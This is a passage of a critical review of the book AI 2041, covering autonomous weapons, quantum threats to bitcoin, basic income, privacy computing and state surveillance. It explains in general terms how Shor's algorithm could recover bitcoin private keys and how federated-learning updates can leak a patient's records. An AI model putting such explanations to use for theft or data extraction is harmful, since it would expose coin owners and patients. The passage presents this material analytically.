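Lee now sees accountability as the human advantage. AI "can't take accountability", he said, so every consequential task needs a person who directs the AI workers and answers to the board. This resembles his 2021 idea of one person managing "a bunch of AI", which has held up well. It's less comforting as an answer to unemployment, because a company that added 10,000 AI workers, as Lee imagines, wouldn't need 10,000 people to answer for them.

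### Autonomous weapons in "Quantum Genocide"

Marc Rousseau, a physicist who has lost people he loved to climate disasters, makes a breakthrough in quantum computing and uses it to take revenge. He sends drones to kill the people on a "Doomsday Blacklist", whom he blames for inaction on the climate. He also prepares nuclear attacks disguised as space cargo. A crew of hackers who had gone to Iceland to steal bitcoin tries to stop him.

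Lee adapted the weapons part of his essay for *The Atlantic* as *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (Lee, 2021). It describes autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, as the third such revolution, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Lee wrote that a hobbyist could build an assassin drone for less than $1,000, and that a swarm of 10,000 able to "wipe out half a city" might cost $10 million. The price is just 10,000 times $1,000, but the damage looks exaggerated, because if each drone killed one person, the swarm could kill half the people in a town of only 20,000. He also says that "one such drone" nearly killed Venezuela's president in 2018, although people flew the drones in that attack by remote control.

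Lee's main argument is that small drones weaken deterrence. An attack makes sense to a ruthless attacker only if the expected gain is larger than the expected damage from retaliation. If one state launches a nuclear strike on another, retaliation is almost certain and could destroy the attacker's country. Lee argues that drones make retaliation less likely, because nobody may be able to trace them. Terrorists also have less to lose from retaliation because they have no cities, and an attacker using drones doesn't have to die, as a suicide bomber does. Since machines react very fast, one unexplained attack could escalate, possibly to nuclear war.

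This is persuasive for assassinations but less so for wars. Buying, storing and launching a large swarm leaves evidence, and governments often want credit for an attack. In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to hit bombers on their airfields. Ukraine claimed responsibility the same day. The raid does support Lee in another way, because Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and that did not prevent the attack.

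Lee considered three remedies and found problems with each:

- **A human decision on every killing.** This gives up the speed that makes the weapons attractive, is easy to evade, and depends on the judgement of whoever makes the decision.
- **A ban.** Bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons seem to have worked, but the United States, Britain and Russia opposed this one.
- **Regulation.** Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and how to inspect for violations.

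Parsons reports that a month after the essay appeared, Lee thought it was probably too late for a complete ban or a rule that only humans may fire weapons. Lee suggested laws, and hardware that could detect misuse, and feared that the world might not act until a catastrophe happened.

Since then drones have become the leading cause of battlefield deaths in Ukraine, by most estimates. People still pilot most of them, though some can steer themselves over the final stretch once a pilot has picked the target. The Ukrainian company Saker claimed in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out small attacks in which the AI chose whom to kill, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who has invested in military drones, goes beyond Lee and calls AI and drones "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". But he also argues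 in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* for studying the whole system that lets an army see, decide and strike. If he is right, a loner like Rousseau with a warehouse of drones is a less typical danger than Lee's essay implies.

Lee was right that a treaty would be difficult. In November 2025 a UN committee voted 156 to 5 for work towards rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia voted against. Negotiators under the UN's convention on conventional weapons decide by consensus, so either country can block a text. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official who studies these weapons, also considers a total ban unlikely. But he disputes that there is an arms race, and told Rodriguez that AI takes up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. That figure covers AI spending across the whole department, while Lee's point was that these weapons are cheap.

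### Quantum computers and bitcoin

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both. Physical qubits are error-prone, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit. According to the same blogger's summary of the book, Lee gave an 80 percent chance that by 2041 a working machine would have 4,000 logical qubits, built from more than a million physical ones, and would be able to break bitcoin's encryption.

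The danger to bitcoin comes from the way owners prove that coins are theirs:

1. The owner has a private key, a secret number *d* chosen from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.
2. Software computes a public key, *Q* = *dG*. Here *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve, and *dG* means adding *G* to itself *d* times by the curve's own rule for addition. This takes a fraction of a second. Working back from *Q* to *d* would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best known method, which is hopeless.
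3. To spend coins, the owner uses *d* to sign the transaction, and anyone can check the signature with *Q*. The network verifies only that the signer knew *d*.
4. Shor's algorithm, a quantum method from 1994, works with the function *f*(*a*, *b*) = *aG* + *bQ*. Since *Q* = *dG*, adding *d* to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b* leaves the result unchanged. A quantum computer evaluates *f* on a combination of all the pairs at once and uses interference to find this repeating pattern, which reveals *d*.
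5. The thief can now sign exactly as the owner would.

A modern bitcoin address usually hides *Q* until the owner first spends from it. Many early addresses made it public, and people who reuse an address expose it again. In *Bitcoin's Final Boss (Quantum)*, Altucher estimates that about 6 million coins, 30 percent of the supply, are vulnerable. They include about 1.1 million that probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unknown inventor. Chen's hackers are after Nakamoto's fortune, which is a technically sensible target.

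Current quantum computers are far too small. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025) describes IBM and Google devices with over 100 qubits and about one error per thousand two-qubit operations. The largest machines had about 1,500 physical qubits in late 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Will AI-Accelerated Quantum Computing Break Bitcoin in 2026?* That number would have to double about every 19 months to reach Lee's million qubits by 2041.

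But estimates of how many qubits it would take to break bitcoin keys have fallen. CoinMarketCap cites a 2017 Microsoft paper that put the number at roughly 2,330 logical qubits. Fortune (2025) gives a ratio of 1,000 physical qubits to each logical one for current technology, which would mean about 2.3 million physical qubits. The quantum computing company Alice & Bob hopes to reduce the ratio to 20 within about five years, which would lower the total to about 47,000. *How AI just dramatically sped up the quantum risk for Bitcoin* (Fenton, 2026) reports that a spring 2026 paper from the start-up Oratomic suggested 10,000 qubits made from neutral atoms might be enough, a tenth of an earlier estimate for a design called the Pinnacle Architecture. Getting there from 1,500 qubits would take fewer than three doublings.

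A machine's speed matters as well as its size. Neutral-atom machines run much more slowly than superconducting ones, so an early attacker might be able to empty an old wallet but not intercept a payment in progress. Even so, bitcoin could become breakable well before 2041 on a machine with far fewer than 4,000 logical qubits. Lee's forecast might then be wrong as worded even though the danger he inferred from it had arrived. Outsiders may also get little warning. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson expects researchers to stop publishing detailed estimates at some point, to avoid helping adversaries.

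Bitcoin could switch to signatures designed to resist quantum computers, but owners would have to move their coins, and nobody can move coins whose keys are lost. The new signatures also need scrutiny. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems of the kind they rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) found that the attack doesn't break the current US standards, and advised continuing the switch to them.

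### Money and robots in "Dreaming of Plenitude"

The last story imagines plenitude, the book's word for an economy in which most goods cost almost nothing to make. Keira, a young Aboriginal woman in Brisbane, looks after Joanna, an ecologist with early Alzheimer's disease. Australia has given its citizens a Basic Life Card, which covers food, housing, healthcare and simple recreation. Hernandez notes that the card limits what people can exchange their credits for, to keep them from buying alcohol and drugs. Otherwise, the card is similar to the basic income that fails in "The Job Savior".

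Australia adds a second currency, Moola, to give people a purpose. A wristband listens to its wearer's dealings with others, and an AI scores them for empathy and compassion. Moola can't buy anything, but a high score brings privileges that can be worth a lot of money, such as a place at the top of job search results. The system is flawed because people start pursuing the score. It rewards whatever the wristband can detect, and people can sound compassionate without being so, especially when a job is at stake. The insurer in "The Golden Elephant" makes much the same mistake with its premiums.

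Lee argues that cheap energy, materials and robot labour would bring plenitude. He reasons that almost everything takes energy to produce, so cheap power would also make water, materials, manufacturing and computing cheaper. With robots doing the work, most manufactured goods would then cost little more than their materials. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, the book predicts that solar and wind will be the main source of power in much of the developed world by 2041. It also quotes a forecast by the think tank RethinkX that, with $2 trillion of investment by 2030, the price of American energy would fall to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a quarter of the price at the time.

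The growth of solar and wind is roughly on course. They produced 30 percent of the European Union's electricity in 2025, more than fossil fuels for the first time, according to Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026*. In 2020 they produced about 20 percent, and if they keep gaining two points a year, they will pass half around 2035. The United States is behind Europe, with about 17 percent in 2024. These figures cover only electricity, and most cars, furnaces and boilers still burn fuel. If "powered" means all energy, Lee's forecast is much less likely to come true.

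Electricity prices have risen instead of falling, from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour for American households in 2020 to about 17 in 2025. Part of the problem is that 3 cents is a plausible cost for generating power at a very good site, but households also pay for the wires, maintenance and supply at night. Lee's "super power", the surplus on sunny or windy days that costs nearly nothing, is more realistic. In November 2025 the Australian government announced a plan for electricity companies to offer households at least three hours of free electricity around midday from July 2026. The plan covers Brisbane, where Chen set the story.

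Household robots are much further from what Lee described. He expected one machine that takes a pile of greasy pots and returns them clean, dry and sorted, and another that turns raw ingredients into a cooked dish. He wrote that the components existed in 2021 and that companies would refine and combine them over the following decade. His prediction that robots will do almost all household chores is hard to reconcile with his jobs essay, where he says that AI will probably still struggle with dexterity in 2041 and can't cope with "unknown and unstructured spaces". A family kitchen is such a space, and although his special-purpose machines would avoid some of the difficulty, they wouldn't make beds or put away toys.

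In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. In *I Tried the Robot That's Coming to Live With You*, Stern (2025) watched Neo take about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher while a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled it from another room.

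## How was the book received, and which criticisms hold?

Most reviewers liked *AI 2041*, including several who found serious faults in it. Their main objections were that the book promotes AI, that it ignores what a tyrant could do with the technology, and that its lessons get in the way of its stories. The objection about tyrants holds up best.

### Lists, reviews and endorsements

Penguin Random House advertises the book as one of the year's best according to *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*. The *Post*'s selection is weaker praise than the advertising suggests. The newspaper's *Best science fiction and fantasy of the year* (2021) is a conversation between the novelists Silvia Moreno-Garcia and Lavie Tidhar about what they had been reading. Locus' *Washington Post Best Books of 2021* (2021) lists 30 titles from that conversation, including a 2005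 novel that Moreno-Garcia mentions only as a comparison. Tidhar calls another anthology "superb" but gives *AI 2041* one neutral sentence, describing it as "a melding of fiction and fact about our coming AI overlords".

Newspaper reviews were friendlier, at least in the publisher's extracts. *The Wall Street Journal* called the book an "inspired collaboration". For the paperback, Penguin Random House also quotes "dazzling" from *The New York Times* and "brims with intriguing insights" from the *Financial Times*. Author Wars lists two *New York Times* pieces on the book, one by the science fiction critic Amal El-Mohtar in December 2021 and another by the novelist Stephen Marche in February 2024, just before the paperback came out.

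The publisher also prints endorsements from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the investors Mark Cuban and Ray Dalio, and the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington. These are better evidence of Lee's standing in the industry than of the book's quality, because publishers ask well-known people for endorsements, and Nadella and Benioff ran companies that sold AI.

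Some reviewers were more interested in Chen's stories. In the *Hong Kong Review of Books*, Zhao (2022) took the book as evidence that a "Golden Era" of Chinese science fiction was at hand, as the novelist Han Song had announced. When an Italian edition appeared in 2023, *il manifesto global* called Lee and Chen "the perfect duo" and said Lee supplied the "hardware" for Chen's fiction.

### Does the book promote AI?

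Hernandez, reviewing the book in the online magazine *Blood Knife*, accuses it of "AI boosterism". He quotes Lee's claim that AI "will open the door to a radiant future for humanity". He also complains that Lee and Chen treat a new caste system as a worst case that only countries refusing to keep up would face.

Lee has money at stake. According to Parsons, he said in October 2021 that replacing people was the main selling point of 80 percent of the AI companies his firm invests in. She also mentions UiPath, a software company working out how to replace 40 to 70 percent of entry-level jobs in areas such as accounting and human resources.

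However, the book's plots include blackmail, discrimination, mass unemployment and attempted mass murder, which would be unusual in promotional material. Hernandez acknowledges the dark details but doesn't always read them fairly. He presents the fake virtual jobs in "The Job Savior" as Chen's solution to unemployment, although Chen has a trainee expose them as pointless. His view that the idea is chilling is better supported, since the company behind the fake jobs ends up as a partner of its rival.

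Lee's warnings about job displacement are weaker evidence of balance than they seem. Mass displacement would hurt workers, but it would also mean more sales for companies whose products replace them, and Lee invests in such companies. His retraining proposals are better evidence, because they would be expensive and do little for those companies.

Lee and Chen openly wanted to correct what they saw as excessive gloom about AI. Mal Warwick on Books quotes the introduction's argument that AI's contributions "need to be explored as deeply as its challenges". Parsons reports Lee's belief that too much negativity could make bad outcomes self-fulfilling. That could happen if, for instance, fear drives careful people out of the field. But optimism can do similar damage, because readers who expect someone to solve a problem have less reason to work on it. Chen shares some of Lee's optimism. Haime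 (2022), in *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling*, reports Chen's view that technology is "the only valid tool we have right now".

The charge of boosterism fits Lee's conclusions better than Chen's plots. In the *Time* excerpt, Lee says he is "confident" that regulation, private initiatives and technology will together deal with AI's risks, as they did with the risks of earlier technologies. He argues that technology is often the best cure for the problems it causes, citing the circuit breaker and anti-virus software.

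The circuit breaker is a poor model for the next problem Lee discusses, internet companies' use of AI to target people with addictive content. A householder who buys a circuit breaker protects their own house, whereas an internet company that weakened its targeting would lose money for its users' benefit. Lee himself says that such companies are unlikely to regulate themselves for this reason. He suggests that watchdogs publish dashboards of complaints about fake news and bias, and that investors find ways to reward companies for making users wealthier, wiser or happier over the long term. Dashboards might shame a company into improving, but Lee doesn't explain why investors would accept lower profits, so his confidence has little support.

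### "Isle of Happiness" and privacy

The magnate in "Isle of Happiness" wants AI to make his chosen guests happy, and Wolfe thinks his efforts show only how hard happiness is to quantify. Anything the island could measure, such as smiles or heart rates, is only a stand-in for happiness, and measuring it means watching people very closely. Lee's essay therefore moves from happiness to personal data. It covers the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and then "privacy computing", methods for training AI on data that the AI's owner never sees.

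One of these methods is federated learning. Suppose three hospitals want to train a shared model to detect a disease but can't show one another their patients' records:

1. A central server sends each hospital the same model, which is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, which changes the weights slightly.
3. The hospitals send back the new weights and keep the records.
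4. The server averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of patients. With 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, the new model is 0.1*w*₁ + 0.3*w*₂ + 0.6*w*₃, where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the three sets of weights.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

Even if the records never leave the hospital, they can sometimes be worked out from the model's weights. In the simplest case, a hospital makes one training step on one patient. Let *x* be the patient's measurements, *y* the true diagnosis (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and *p* the probability of illness that the model predicted. In a standard simple model, training changes the weights in proportion to (*p* − *y*)*x* and a separate constant term in proportion to (*p* − *y*). Anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second and recover *x* exactly.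 Training on many patients at once makes this much harder. Engineers can also add random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, or have the hospitals disguise their weights with random numbers that cancel out in the total.

A trusted execution environment, by contrast, is a sealed area of a computer chip that receives data in encrypted form. Before sending anything, the owner of the data checks which program the chip is running. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the program, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches a program the owner has approved, the owner releases the key to the data. The chip then decrypts the data and trains the model inside the sealed area, and outputs only the result.

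The third method Lee mentions is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. He wrote that it didn't yet work for deep learning. He admitted that all three methods had bottlenecks but expected significant progress over twenty years. His forecast looks right so far. Google has used federated learning to improve its phone keyboard since 2017, and Nvidia has built trusted execution environments into its leading AI chips since the H100 generation.

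### Abuse by governments

Robbins, who reviewed the book from Shenzhen for the English-language magazine *The World of Chinese*, credits Lee with discussing privacy, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. But he argues that the book still treats corrupt and self-serving tyrants using AI to entrench themselves as "unimaginable, or at least unspeakable". In China, where he was writing, a government programme called "Sharp Eyes", launched in 2015, had helped to fill cities with facial recognition cameras. In 2020 some property firms were also secretly collecting customers' biometric data to identify first-time buyers, who qualified for a large discount.

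Lee and Chen do write about political violence. The gang in "Gods Behind the Masks" wants to stir up ethnic hatred, and Lee's essay on weapons discusses states at war. But neither chapter is about a government using AI to control its own citizens. According to Penguin Random House, Lee lives in Beijing and Chen in Beijing and Shanghai. Robbins may have had this in mind when he wrote "unspeakable", although he doesn't accuse them of censoring themselves.

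Privacy computing does little to fill the gap. It protects people from an organisation that wants to learn from their data and has agreed not to look at it. A government that controls the system has several ways around that protection:

- It can use the finished model. Suppose that police forces in ten cities train a facial recognition system by federated learning. No force sees another's photographs, and all ten end up with a better tool for finding protesters.
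- It can choose the program. A trusted execution environment proves that the chip is running the approved software. If the state decides what to approve, the chip will faithfully certify a surveillance program.
- It can get at the hardware. In 2025 researchers in Belgium and Britain defeated leading trusted execution environments with a device costing about $50, which they fitted between a processor and its memory. An outside hacker would struggle to do that, but whoever runs the data centre could do it easily.
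- It can collect the data some other way, for example with cameras in the street.

Law is the more natural restraint, but it also has limits here. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, and European police are subject to a separate, looser set of rules. Robbins describes a Chinese privacy law, due to take effect the month after his review, that would let people demand an explanation of an automated decision and opt out of it, but he points out that they may not know an algorithm made the decision. Lee's general scheme is also weak, because it relies on governments to restrain companies without providing any check on governments.

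The book leaves out how officials could misuse a technology in one of Chen's own stories. Robbins notes the "automated health-code restrictions" in the Shanghai of "Contactless Love", which Chen based on the phone codes that decided where people in China could go during the pandemic. Chen used them as the backdrop to a love story. In June 2022, nine months after the book was published, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 uninfected people red. These people were customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits, and the officials wanted to stop them from protesting. Encryption wouldn't have helped, since the officials already had the authority to change the codes.

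### Do the stories work as fiction?

Wolfe was sceptical of books that pair science fiction with "science fact", but this one won him over, partly because he found Lee a lively science writer. He thought Chen's stories were almost case studies in what fiction can do that essays can't, since Lee writes about issues and Chen about people. One of his favourites was "Dreaming of Plenitude", which he said owed its strength entirely to its characters.

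But he also found passages of explanation in the stories that were almost impossible to tell apart from Lee's essays. Robbins had the same complaint, saying that Chen tends "to tell rather than show". His example is Silver Sparrow, the autistic twin, using virtual reality. Chen writes that the boy "felt a new joy flow through him" but doesn't show it in a scene. Robbins also found some turning points clumsy, though he thought Chen had made his gay Nigerian and autistic characters more than props.

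Lee and Chen could fairly answer that they set out to write "a uniquely engaging and accessible primer on AI". Robbins agrees that even a beginner would come away understanding deep learning and blockchains. Much of the explaining is justified because a primer needs it, but the criticism of the flat prose still holds.

The plot can also distort the forecast, as it does in "The Holy Driver". Lee's essay is about the benefits of self-driving cars, but the story's hero takes control from the AI and foils a terrorist attack with manoeuvres that Wolfe compares to a *Fast and Furious* chase. An adventure story needs a hero who drives, whereas Waymo's remote staff only respond to requests for guidance from its cars.

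### What a story adds to a forecast

*Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of scenario-writing about AI and the news, divides scenarios into three kinds. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a chosen goal. *AI 2041* mixes all three. Lee's 80 percent estimates are predictions, most of Chen's plots explore possibilities, and the wish to imagine a future worth living in is normative.

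The mixture can mislead readers, who may apply Lee's 80 percent figure for the technology to the plot as well. Adding details to a story often makes it seem more probable, even though each one makes it less so. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break in relations could happen.

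Nobody should therefore score Chen's plots as predictions. In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, Ken Liu (2026), the novelist who translated Chen's *Waste Tide* into English, objects to judging any science fiction by its predictions. That is a good defence of Chen, but not of Lee, who put a probability on his forecasts and invited readers to check them.

What a plot can do is show a side effect that a list of inventions would leave out. Wolfe's example is "The Golden Elephant", in which an insurer's AI, built to encourage healthy behaviour, becomes more and more intrusive. A list might say only that AI will set insurance premiums. Call that event *A*, and let *S* be the side effect in the story, in which premiums push people of different castes apart. If *S* can't happen without *A*, then

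P(*S*) = P(*A*) × P(*S* | *A*),

where the last term is the chance of the side effect once insurers have the technology. Lee's estimate concerns only P(*A*). Chen's story makes the reader ask about P(*S* | *A*), which may matter more to someone like Sahej. With 80 percent for the technology and, say, 25 percent for the side effect, the chance of both is 20 percent. The 25 percent is invented, and no story could supply the real figure, because a writer can make a rare outcome as vivid as a common one.

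The story's premise, that an insurer could set prices based on a customer's friends, is plausible. In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to price young drivers' car insurance partly on their Facebook posts, until Facebook blocked the scheme. A regulator could look for evidence of pricing based on friends by giving an insurer's system pairs of invented customers with the same health and habits but different friends. If the quotes differed, the customers' friends would be affecting the price.
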